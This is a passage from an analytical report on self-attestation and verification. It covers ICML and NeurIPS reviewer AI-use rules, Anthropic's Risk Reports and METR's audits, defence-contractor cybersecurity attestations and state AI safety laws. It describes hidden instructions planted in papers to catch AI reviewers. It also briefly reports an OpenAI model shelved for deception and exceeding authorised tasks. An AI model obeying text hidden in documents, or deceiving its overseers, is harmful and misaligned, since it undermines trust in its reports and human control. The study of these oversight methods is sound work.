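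The experiment does not show how much the promise itself changed reviewers' behaviour. Reviewers in both groups ticked the same box to affirm that they had followed their group's policy, so the comparison is between two policies. Those under the ban also faced a penalty and a check that, according to the organisers, was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so some may have complied out of fear rather than conscience. Part of the gap between the groups may also come from harmless polishing, which the permissive policy encouraged and the ban ruled out, so the ban may have done less to stop reviewers from delegating their judgement than the gap suggests.

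A conference could measure the effect of the promise alone by putting every reviewer under the same ban, asking a random half to write out a specific commitment before they receive any papers, and comparing the share of each half caught breaking the ban. With as many reviewers as ICML had under its ban, the test could detect a fall of about a quarter in that share. If the promise worked as well as the most effective oath in the tax game, the test would probably detect its effect.

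The flagged reviews are also weak evidence about deterrence. The phrases turned up nearly twice as often under the permissive policy, where they carried no penalty, but the groups compared were not randomised. We do not know whether the 497 rejections changed anyone's behaviour, because the reviewers had already submitted the reviews that led to them. That evidence would have to come from later conferences.

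In a separate part of the experiment, ICML randomly moved a tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed LLM use (1,686 papers) to the ban. It accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. The papers that stayed under the permissive policy got reviews that were about 7% longer and that area chairs rated very slightly better. This is reassuring for authors who worry that the policy affected their chances, but it does not show that LLM-written reviews are as good as human ones. Many reviewers under the ban used LLMs anyway, and some reviewers of the other papers were under the ban too, so even a large difference between human and machine reviews would barely change the averages.

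### Papers that belonged to other people

Rejecting the 497 papers penalised the reviewers who broke their promise not to use AI, and also their co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every submission by a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy, whatever the papers' merit, but the organisers rejected only the papers for which the offender was the nominated reviewer.

There is a reasonable case for this penalty. ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission, in return for the reviews it will receive. If that person lets a chatbot do the work, the authors have not done their share of the reviewing. A milder penalty might also have deterred nobody, because a reviewer who used a chatbot loses nothing he valued if the review is deleted, and has less work to do if he is removed from the pool. Some respondents to the survey by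 Kim and colleagues proposed rejecting the papers of reviewers who submit poor or obviously machine-written reviews.

The case is weaker for the co-authors. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues defend a related penalty, for authors who abuse the system with their own papers, by urging leaders of research groups to be vigilant about what they submit. A group leader can read a paper before submission, but for reviewing she can only nominate someone she trusts. She cannot check a colleague's reviews, because reviewers must keep everything about the manuscripts confidential. ICML's rules also hide each reviewer's assigned policy from everyone else, so she could not have known that her colleague was banned from using AI unless he told her.

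Other survey respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. More of the penalty would then fall on the person who broke the promise, though a student who needs to publish would find a ban far harsher than losing one paper.

### The dispute over hidden instructions

NeurIPS used a similar method later in 2026. Its rules let reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbid them to upload the papers, which are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how reviewers reacted when they discovered the hidden prompts. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the prompts a "poor mechanism"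 that places too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

Auer's experience shows that the instructions can harm innocent authors. When he noticed the hidden text in the first of his eight papers, he assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate an AI reviewer and rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion among other reviewers. His suspicion was understandable, since some authors have done this, and ICML treats it as grounds for rejecting all of an author's submissions. The NeurIPS organisers say they tell reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but this does not help when a reviewer lowers a score without reporting the text.

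Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and ICML's scientific integrity chair, led the ICML effort, helped to develop the technique and shared it with NeurIPS. He told the magazine that researchers had shown "overwhelming support", because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in machine-written text. Shah was defending his own work, but several respondents to the ICML survey also praised the approach.

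How deceptive the hidden text was depends partly on what reviewers had been told. In December 2025, before reviewing began, Agarwal and colleagues announced that ICML planned to use automated tools to detect LLM use, although they did not say which. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule and seen the penalty. The hidden text did not encourage anyone to upload a paper, so it was closer to announced monitoring than to entrapment. This defence does not address a separate complaint from authors about changes to their papers. Atito found the instruction in the version of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for its reviewers, so the conference had altered a document that presented her argument.

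The method also affected reviewers who had broken no rule. ICML ran the same test under the permissive policy and found the phrases in about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, or nearly 1,000. Many of those reviewers may have had an LLM read the paper and polish their text, as the policy allowed, and then sent authors reviews containing two phrases that the reviewers had not chosen.

NeurIPS may have weaker protection against false matches than ICML. ICML's figure of 0.0001 depends on drawing a new pair of phrases at random for each paper. Atito saw the same prompt in all four NeurIPS papers she reviewed, and a human reviewer might easily write the phrases that the magazine quotes from the instructions. If NeurIPS used a few stock phrases throughout, a match would be much weaker evidence, and the organisers would need other evidence before punishing anyone. The NeurIPS organisers declined to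 discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective, and they do not appear to have published how many reviewers it caught.

Some reviewers in the ICML survey called the hidden instructions "already obsolete" and expected any rule on LLM use to be very hard to enforce. A recurring proposal was for conferences to supply an approved LLM and keep logs of its use. The logs would let conferences audit what reviewers did with that system, but not what they did elsewhere. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe their LLM use without stigma. This could work where LLMs are allowed, but under a ban like ICML's, admitting LLM use could get the reviewer's own paper rejected.

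## AI developers' reports on their own safety frameworks

ICML's organisers wrote the rule on AI use, looked for violations and imposed the penalties, while the reviewers only promised to comply. An AI developer with a safety framework does nearly all of this itself. It decides which capabilities count as dangerous, tests its own models for them and reports whether it followed its policy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and still calls the framework voluntary. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as biological weapons needs adequate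 safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework critical capability levels and relies on regular tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

In reports under these frameworks, developers make a series of linked claims. For example, a developer worried that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon reports that it tested the model for this ability and that the result was below the threshold at which its framework calls for stronger protection. Such a result is reassuring only if the test could have revealed the ability. If the result was above the threshold, the developer reports that the protection is in place.

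### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model after its release, but until then outsiders depend on the developer's description of its own tests, which may omit testing flaws that lower the model's score. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Someone who read only that a model was below the threshold would not have known about these omissions, although the company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

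*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers interested in cybersecurity on the company's own report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Models now score so high on these tests that the results no longer show how capable the models are.

The thresholds are public, but deciding whether a model has reached one takes judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

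METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that month's Risk Report. The report argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, which METR thought was nearly useless for estimating risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. Readers of the report therefore could not tell whether its conclusion was right.

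Outsiders can most easily check the safeguards that face the public. They can try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and Anthropic pays people who find ways to do it. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's defences against theft or its monitoring of models that only employees use. A company may also be mistaken about its own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological weapons requests. During those months, an employee could have attested in good faith that the safeguard was working.

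In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst of what it knew, which readers cannot test.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how the company judges its own progress. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It set a deadline of January 2027 and said it was only moderately confident of meeting it. In October, it marked the goal as completed after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Unlike many attestations, the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it, but Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the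 comparison and judged the result.

Evaluators sometimes rely on self-attestation too. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. How far the answers justified that confidence depends partly on the questions, but METR redacted the specific wording from its public report, according to Lucas Sato, who works there. He adds that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. At STAI-X, authors' declarations directed the checking agent towards some faults and away from others, and a developer's answers could have the same effect on an evaluator.

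### Scores for voluntary promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

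A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. High scores are not conclusive either, because they rest on what the companies chose to publish.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, since even a framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Like a count of checklist items in a trial report, these scores measure what is in a document. A company could write an excellent framework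 and ignore it, or take precautions that its framework doesn't mention.

Some evidence of broken promises comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it reported several lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. Its admissions of these lapses are credible, as are the admissions in *Nature* papers that nobody was blinded.

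Anthropic then extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but authors can't revise a reporting checklist, such as CONSORT for clinical trials, when they can't meet one of its requirements.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, changed much more. According to Semafor, Anthropic had previously promised to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new version replaced this promise with more flexible responses. One executive argued that a unilateral commitment made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate.

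Any score of how well a company keeps its safety promises has to account for changes to the policy that contains them. A company could comply fully with both the old and the new policy, yet respond very differently to the same dangerous model under each.

### METR's audit of Anthropic's claim about research speed

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a claim about the company's threshold for automated research that was checked much more closely than the report's other claims. The company meets this threshold if AI can do the work of its researchers or greatly speeds up the development of new models.

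Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, for example from a hypothetical 10 points a year on some scale to 20. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that increase, though not necessarily all of it, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

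Faster researchers do not necessarily double a company's overall pace, because they may still have to wait for a model to finish training. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had about doubled.

The public August report stated that AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, gave a less reassuring central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

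METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

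Anthropic's statement may therefore have been true, but "less than a factor of 2" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, so readers could not tell whether the company was far from its threshold or almost on it. The statement is vague in the same way as the ICLR disclosures in which authors wrote that AI had "helped" run their experiments. A content check would have found nothing wrong with it. METR found the problem by auditing the statement against the private report.

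### How fast was Anthropic progressing?

METR also made its own estimate of how far research had accelerated. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal metrics on how Anthropic trains its models, and forecasts for future ones. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

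Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the comparison exaggerates the acceleration.

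METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI (1 + 0.2 × 1). METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The published figures alone are not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's conclusion also depends on unpublished evidence.

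### The redactions and the limits of access

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The removed items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

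Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

This is a reasonable concern, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help a careless competitor. It would also help any other competitor, so the redactions protect Anthropic's business as well as public safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

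The company also had some control over what METR examined. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

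An earlier review gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the report's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text. This restraint counts in Anthropic's favour, but a developer with something to hide could have used the same right to suppress the findings.

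### A threshold met on expectations

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed a prospectus warning that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The table shows how Anthropic's published position on the threshold changed, along with METR's findings.

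| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | Threshold plausibly crossed by 15 July; pace in October about double |
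| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Threshold met |

In the last of these documents, Anthropic stated that it had based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. The determination is also compatible with the statement about Mythos 5.2, which concerns a single model rather than the company's future progress.

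The prospectus gives a good reason for relying on expectations, which is that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so an early warning issued only once the evidence was certain would come late. Anthropic had just admitted that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards.

Expectations are much harder to check, though. The filing does not state which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish. Outsiders can see that Anthropic made a cautious declaration, but they can't judge whether the timing was right. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already concluded from the assessment and the policy that the company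 had crossed the threshold. She was not describing her own investigation.

The audit may have prompted the declaration, but the timing does not prove it. The declaration came five days after METR published its findings, and Anthropic must have seen them earlier to make its redactions. However, Anthropic's researchers were following the same data, and the prospectus was a separate reason to be careful because securities law penalises misleading statements to investors.

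There is less evidence that Anthropic has changed how it develops AI. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

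The looser policy may have made the declaration easier. When a company has promised to stop training at a threshold, admitting that it has reached that threshold could do it serious harm. In the deterrence condition, d is large, and the company has a strong reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Removing the promise lowers d and makes it easier to be candid, but the declaration then gives outsiders less assurance that anything will change.

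### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI visibly changed its conduct when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

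Giving up a planned release is better evidence that a company takes safety seriously than a statement saying so, because it requires a sacrifice. It suggests that an internal check can stop a release when the people running the check have enough influence. But outsiders know about the test results only from OpenAI and the press. They can't tell how close the decision was, or how many other models OpenAI released after similar results.

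The case also provides little evidence about whether publishing a framework changes conduct. OpenAI might have held the model back without one for commercial reasons, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of the framework would be a model that customers loved and that failed only an evaluation for a danger they would never encounter.

### What the journal studies would predict

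If developers behave like authors, a safety framework that no one checks will probably make their reports longer and more detailed but change their conduct little. Companies will probably give harmless details readily and be vague where precision would be awkward. A knowledgeable reader with access to the underlying evidence will probably be able to identify specific faults, as the specialist did at *BMJ Open*, but is likely to affect the company's decisions only if ignoring her could harm it.

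Anthropic's August report was long and in places very candid, but it was imprecise about the number that determined whether the company had reached its threshold. METR identified that weakness in its audit and suggested better wording. We don't yet know whether Anthropic will run its research differently as a result. This is also a single case, chosen because it was well documented, so it can't show how companies usually behave.

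One reason to be careful with the comparison is that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. *PLOS ONE* could randomise 1,689 manuscripts, but nobody could randomly assign these companies to have a framework. But having so few companies makes thorough audits practical. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. In that time the *BMJ Open* specialist could have checked about 760 manuscripts, though only for eight items each.

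Companies are also watched more closely than authors. An author who lets a chatbot write a paper may be the only person who knows, whereas hundreds of employees may know what a developer's tests found. Anthropic's policy for employees who report breaches of its framework forbids retaliation against them. Journalists, investors and rival companies also look for faults. False statements may therefore be more likely to be caught than at a journal, even without a formal audit.

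The incentives are also less predictable. Disclosing AI use tends to make people trust an author somewhat less, but a company that announces that its research pace has doubled may both alarm regulators and attract investors. We therefore can't assume that a developer will always want to understate what its models can do. It may want to overstate their capability and understate their danger, even though the two are nearly the same for automated research.

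A journal can refuse a paper whose authors won't answer its questions, but METR could not stop Anthropic from going ahead with a release. It also needed the company's permission to see the evidence and publish the details. Its main sanction was to state publicly that it disagreed or had been refused something, which can damage a company's reputation.

The largest difference is that a checklist covers what researchers did, while a claim that a model poses a low risk concerns events that may never happen. Laboratory records might show whether researchers blinded their assessors, but a risk estimate is much harder to check. Suppose a company puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 20%. The chance of five years without one would still be about 33% (0.8⁵), compared with 95% if the company was right. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the company's figure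 by only about three to one, and waiting for a catastrophe would be an unacceptable way to discover an error.

Forecasts of research progress are easier to test, because the results arrive within months and the test doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. Anthropic could write down the acceleration it expects by a certain date, give the forecast to METR in confidence, and allow METR to publish it once the details would no longer help competitors. The company's next declaration about the threshold would then come with a record of how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

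## Laws and outside certification that back up self-attestation

METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and it had no power to punish the company. A law can provide both access and penalties. The closest precedent with outcome data comes from US defence contractors, who attested to their own cybersecurity for years. Government auditors later inspected some of their networks, and contractors who had lied could face heavy damages.

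### What auditors found on contractors' networks

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon. Many hold controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but needs protection, such as technical data with a military use. Since 2016, these companies have had to meet 110 security requirements from a government standard, NIST SP 800-171, including controlling who can log in, scanning for malicious code and promptly fixing known weaknesses. A company bidding for a contract had to attest that it complied or would comply, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

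Between 2018 and 2023, the same office published five audits covering 29 contractors. Four found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or two-factor authentication, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix security weaknesses. All five found that Pentagon officials had no process for verifying the compliance that contractors attested to.

The audits do not show how common false attestations were. For the audit published in 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General chose 26 of 12,075 contractors without random sampling and assessed the security of nine. Contractors could also attest that they would comply later, so a missing safeguard did not always mean a false statement. John Ellis, of the Defense Contract Management Agency, said that only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over several years met the standard, according to PubKGroup, a news service on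 government contracts. If the agency mostly assessed companies it was already worried about, contractors in general would have done better.

### A score of 104 that should have been −142

The Pentagon later asked contractors to score themselves. A company that meets every requirement gets 110 points. A company loses one point for each requirement it misses, or more if the requirement is important, so the lowest possible score is −203.

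In January 2021, a contractor called MORSE reported a score of 104, which implies that it had missed at most six requirements. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, MORSE had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, or about 86 of the 110, and it kept reporting 104. For three years MORSE had also lacked the written security plans that its contracts required, which an official would have discovered by asking for them.

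The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim as of 2023. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The court keeps their complaint secret from the company while the Department of Justice investigates. A whistleblower filed such a suit against MORSE, and the company agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million after an investigation of more than two years.

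MORSE denies any wrongdoing. It told SecurityWeek that it had settled to avoid the expense of litigation, that nobody had breached the government's data, and that an outside party had since validated a score of 110. If that score is accurate, the company went from missing about 86 requirements to missing none, a larger change in conduct than any the journal studies recorded. But this is only one case, and the company was also preparing for a new certification scheme that would have required the same work.

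The Act is stronger than a journal's sanction partly because it rewards insiders who come forward. Someone who works on a company's network may know that the company's score is false, even if no official ever inspects the network. In the deterrence condition, whistleblowers raise the probability of getting caught (p), and triple damages raise the penalty (F).

Even so, p, the chance of exposure, may be too low. If the missing safeguards cost $500,000 (an invented figure) and a contractor expects a $4.6 million penalty for being exposed, a contractor that cares only about money will install them when p is above about 11%. By October 2023, the Inspector General's office had supported investigations of only five contractors under the government's programme against this kind of fraud, compared with the 12,075 contractors that the 2019 audit counted. The Department of Justice may have pursued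 others without the office's help.

The government must also show that the contractor made the false claim knowingly. A company that misreads a requirement can say it made an honest mistake, but that defence is hard to maintain after a consultant has told it the correct score. Besides finding faults, outside assessments therefore make later false attestations easier to punish.

### Outside certification and its suspension

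The Pentagon responded to the audits with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it set up in 2020 and simplified before issuing the final rule in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes CMMC's three levels. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Assessor under the 2024 rule | Assessor since July 2026 |
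|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpublished contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, or an accredited outside firm if the information relates to defence, every three years | The company, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | Requirement suspended |

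The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) also changed the sanction by barring contracting officers from awarding a contract that carries a CMMC requirement to a company without a current passing result. A company that fails the assessment loses the contract, even if nobody proves that it lied.

Self-assessments became compulsory in new contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended that second phase. It also told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from their solicitations, according to Byte Back (2026). The Pentagon, renamed the Department of War, now relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, according to its *About CMMC*.

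Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) lists compliance costs, delays in delivering equipment and a severe shortage of assessors among the official reasons for the suspension. The cost objection has some merit. GAO reported to Congress that the Pentagon had estimated the rule's total cost at about $4 billion a year. That averages about $20,000 a year for each of the Pentagon's 200,000 suppliers, roughly three quarters of which are small businesses. The most expensive type of assessment would cost an estimated $117,768.

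The Pentagon expected even a level 2 self-assessment to cost a small company more than $37,000, according to DefenseScoop. Much of the work is collecting evidence, which an honest company must do whether or not anyone else checks it.

There was also a shortage of assessors. By December 2025, the scheme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If just a tenth of the Pentagon's suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 72 a year. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for what to do if the private sector could not meet demand. It added that officials could waive the requirement, but frequent waivers might defeat the scheme's purpose.

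The Pentagon also could not be sure that the assessors were competent. In January 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned in its *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* that without an effective authorisation process, unqualified firms might certify contractors. In *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*, Shaw reports that the audit found the department had not implemented the process effectively.

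*Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. But Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

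The False Claims Act still applies despite the suspension. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) advises contractors that their legal exposure is, if anything, greater, because the government now relies mainly on the scores they give themselves. The penalty for lying is as high as before, but fewer outside assessors will be there to catch it, so contractors may not feel more exposed.

### Did the prospect of an assessment change anything?

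Surveys provide the only hints. In one that CyberSheath published in August 2026, contractors reported record scores, but only 65% were very or extremely confident that their own score was accurate, down from 89% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Perhaps companies preparing for an outside assessor looked more closely at their networks and found mistakes. They may also have inflated their scores to compete for contracts. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits if contractors doubt their scores.

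According to MeriTalk, only 63% of the contractors in the study that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt, although 97% had used an outside firm to prepare. These companies were assessed before most contracts required it, so they were probably better prepared than average. If more than a third of them still did not pass the first time, many self-assessed scores at other companies are probably too high.

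The preparation is a change in conduct, most likely prompted by the prospect of an assessment. A contractor who finds a missing safeguard can still install it before the assessor arrives, whereas a scientist can't add one to a finished experiment. AI developers can also fix gaps in their safety practices, because most of those practices continue after the company has described them.

### The attestation for federal software

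A separate US rule required companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely. The White House budget office cancelled the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint about "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) reports that each agency may now decide whether to use the attestation form. The firm expects the loss of a common process to create uncertainty for sellers.

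In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who directs the industry body SAFECode, disputes that the form was a burden. He argues that a company with a mature security programme would produce the necessary evidence anyway. He objected instead that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying standard. A company without such a programme would have found the form much harder to complete truthfully, but its answer also mattered most to buyers.

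The government abandoned a compulsory attestation for software in January and fell back on attestation for defence contractors in July, citing burdens both times. Nobody seems to have measured whether the software form made software safer, so "unproven" is a fair description of it, and equally of the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept.

### AI safety laws in California, New York and the EU

Two American states and the European Union have laws requiring AI developers to make statements about safety. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers can show that they meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

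| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must state | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework and a report on each model |
| Who may check | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
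| What they can see | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Required filings | Full reports, further documents on request, and the model itself |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No section of its own | No retaliation, under the code and EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

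SB 53 makes what was a voluntary company framework enforceable by the state. Developers that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The law forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

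The ban on misleading statements could also cover a claim that is vague but true. A court would have to decide whether the claim had misled anyone in a way that mattered. Even if it had, the developer could still invoke the good-faith exception.

The developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalize a developer for violating its framework but can do little if the framework is weak. A developer that fears a penalty may also prefer to write commitments that are hard to break.

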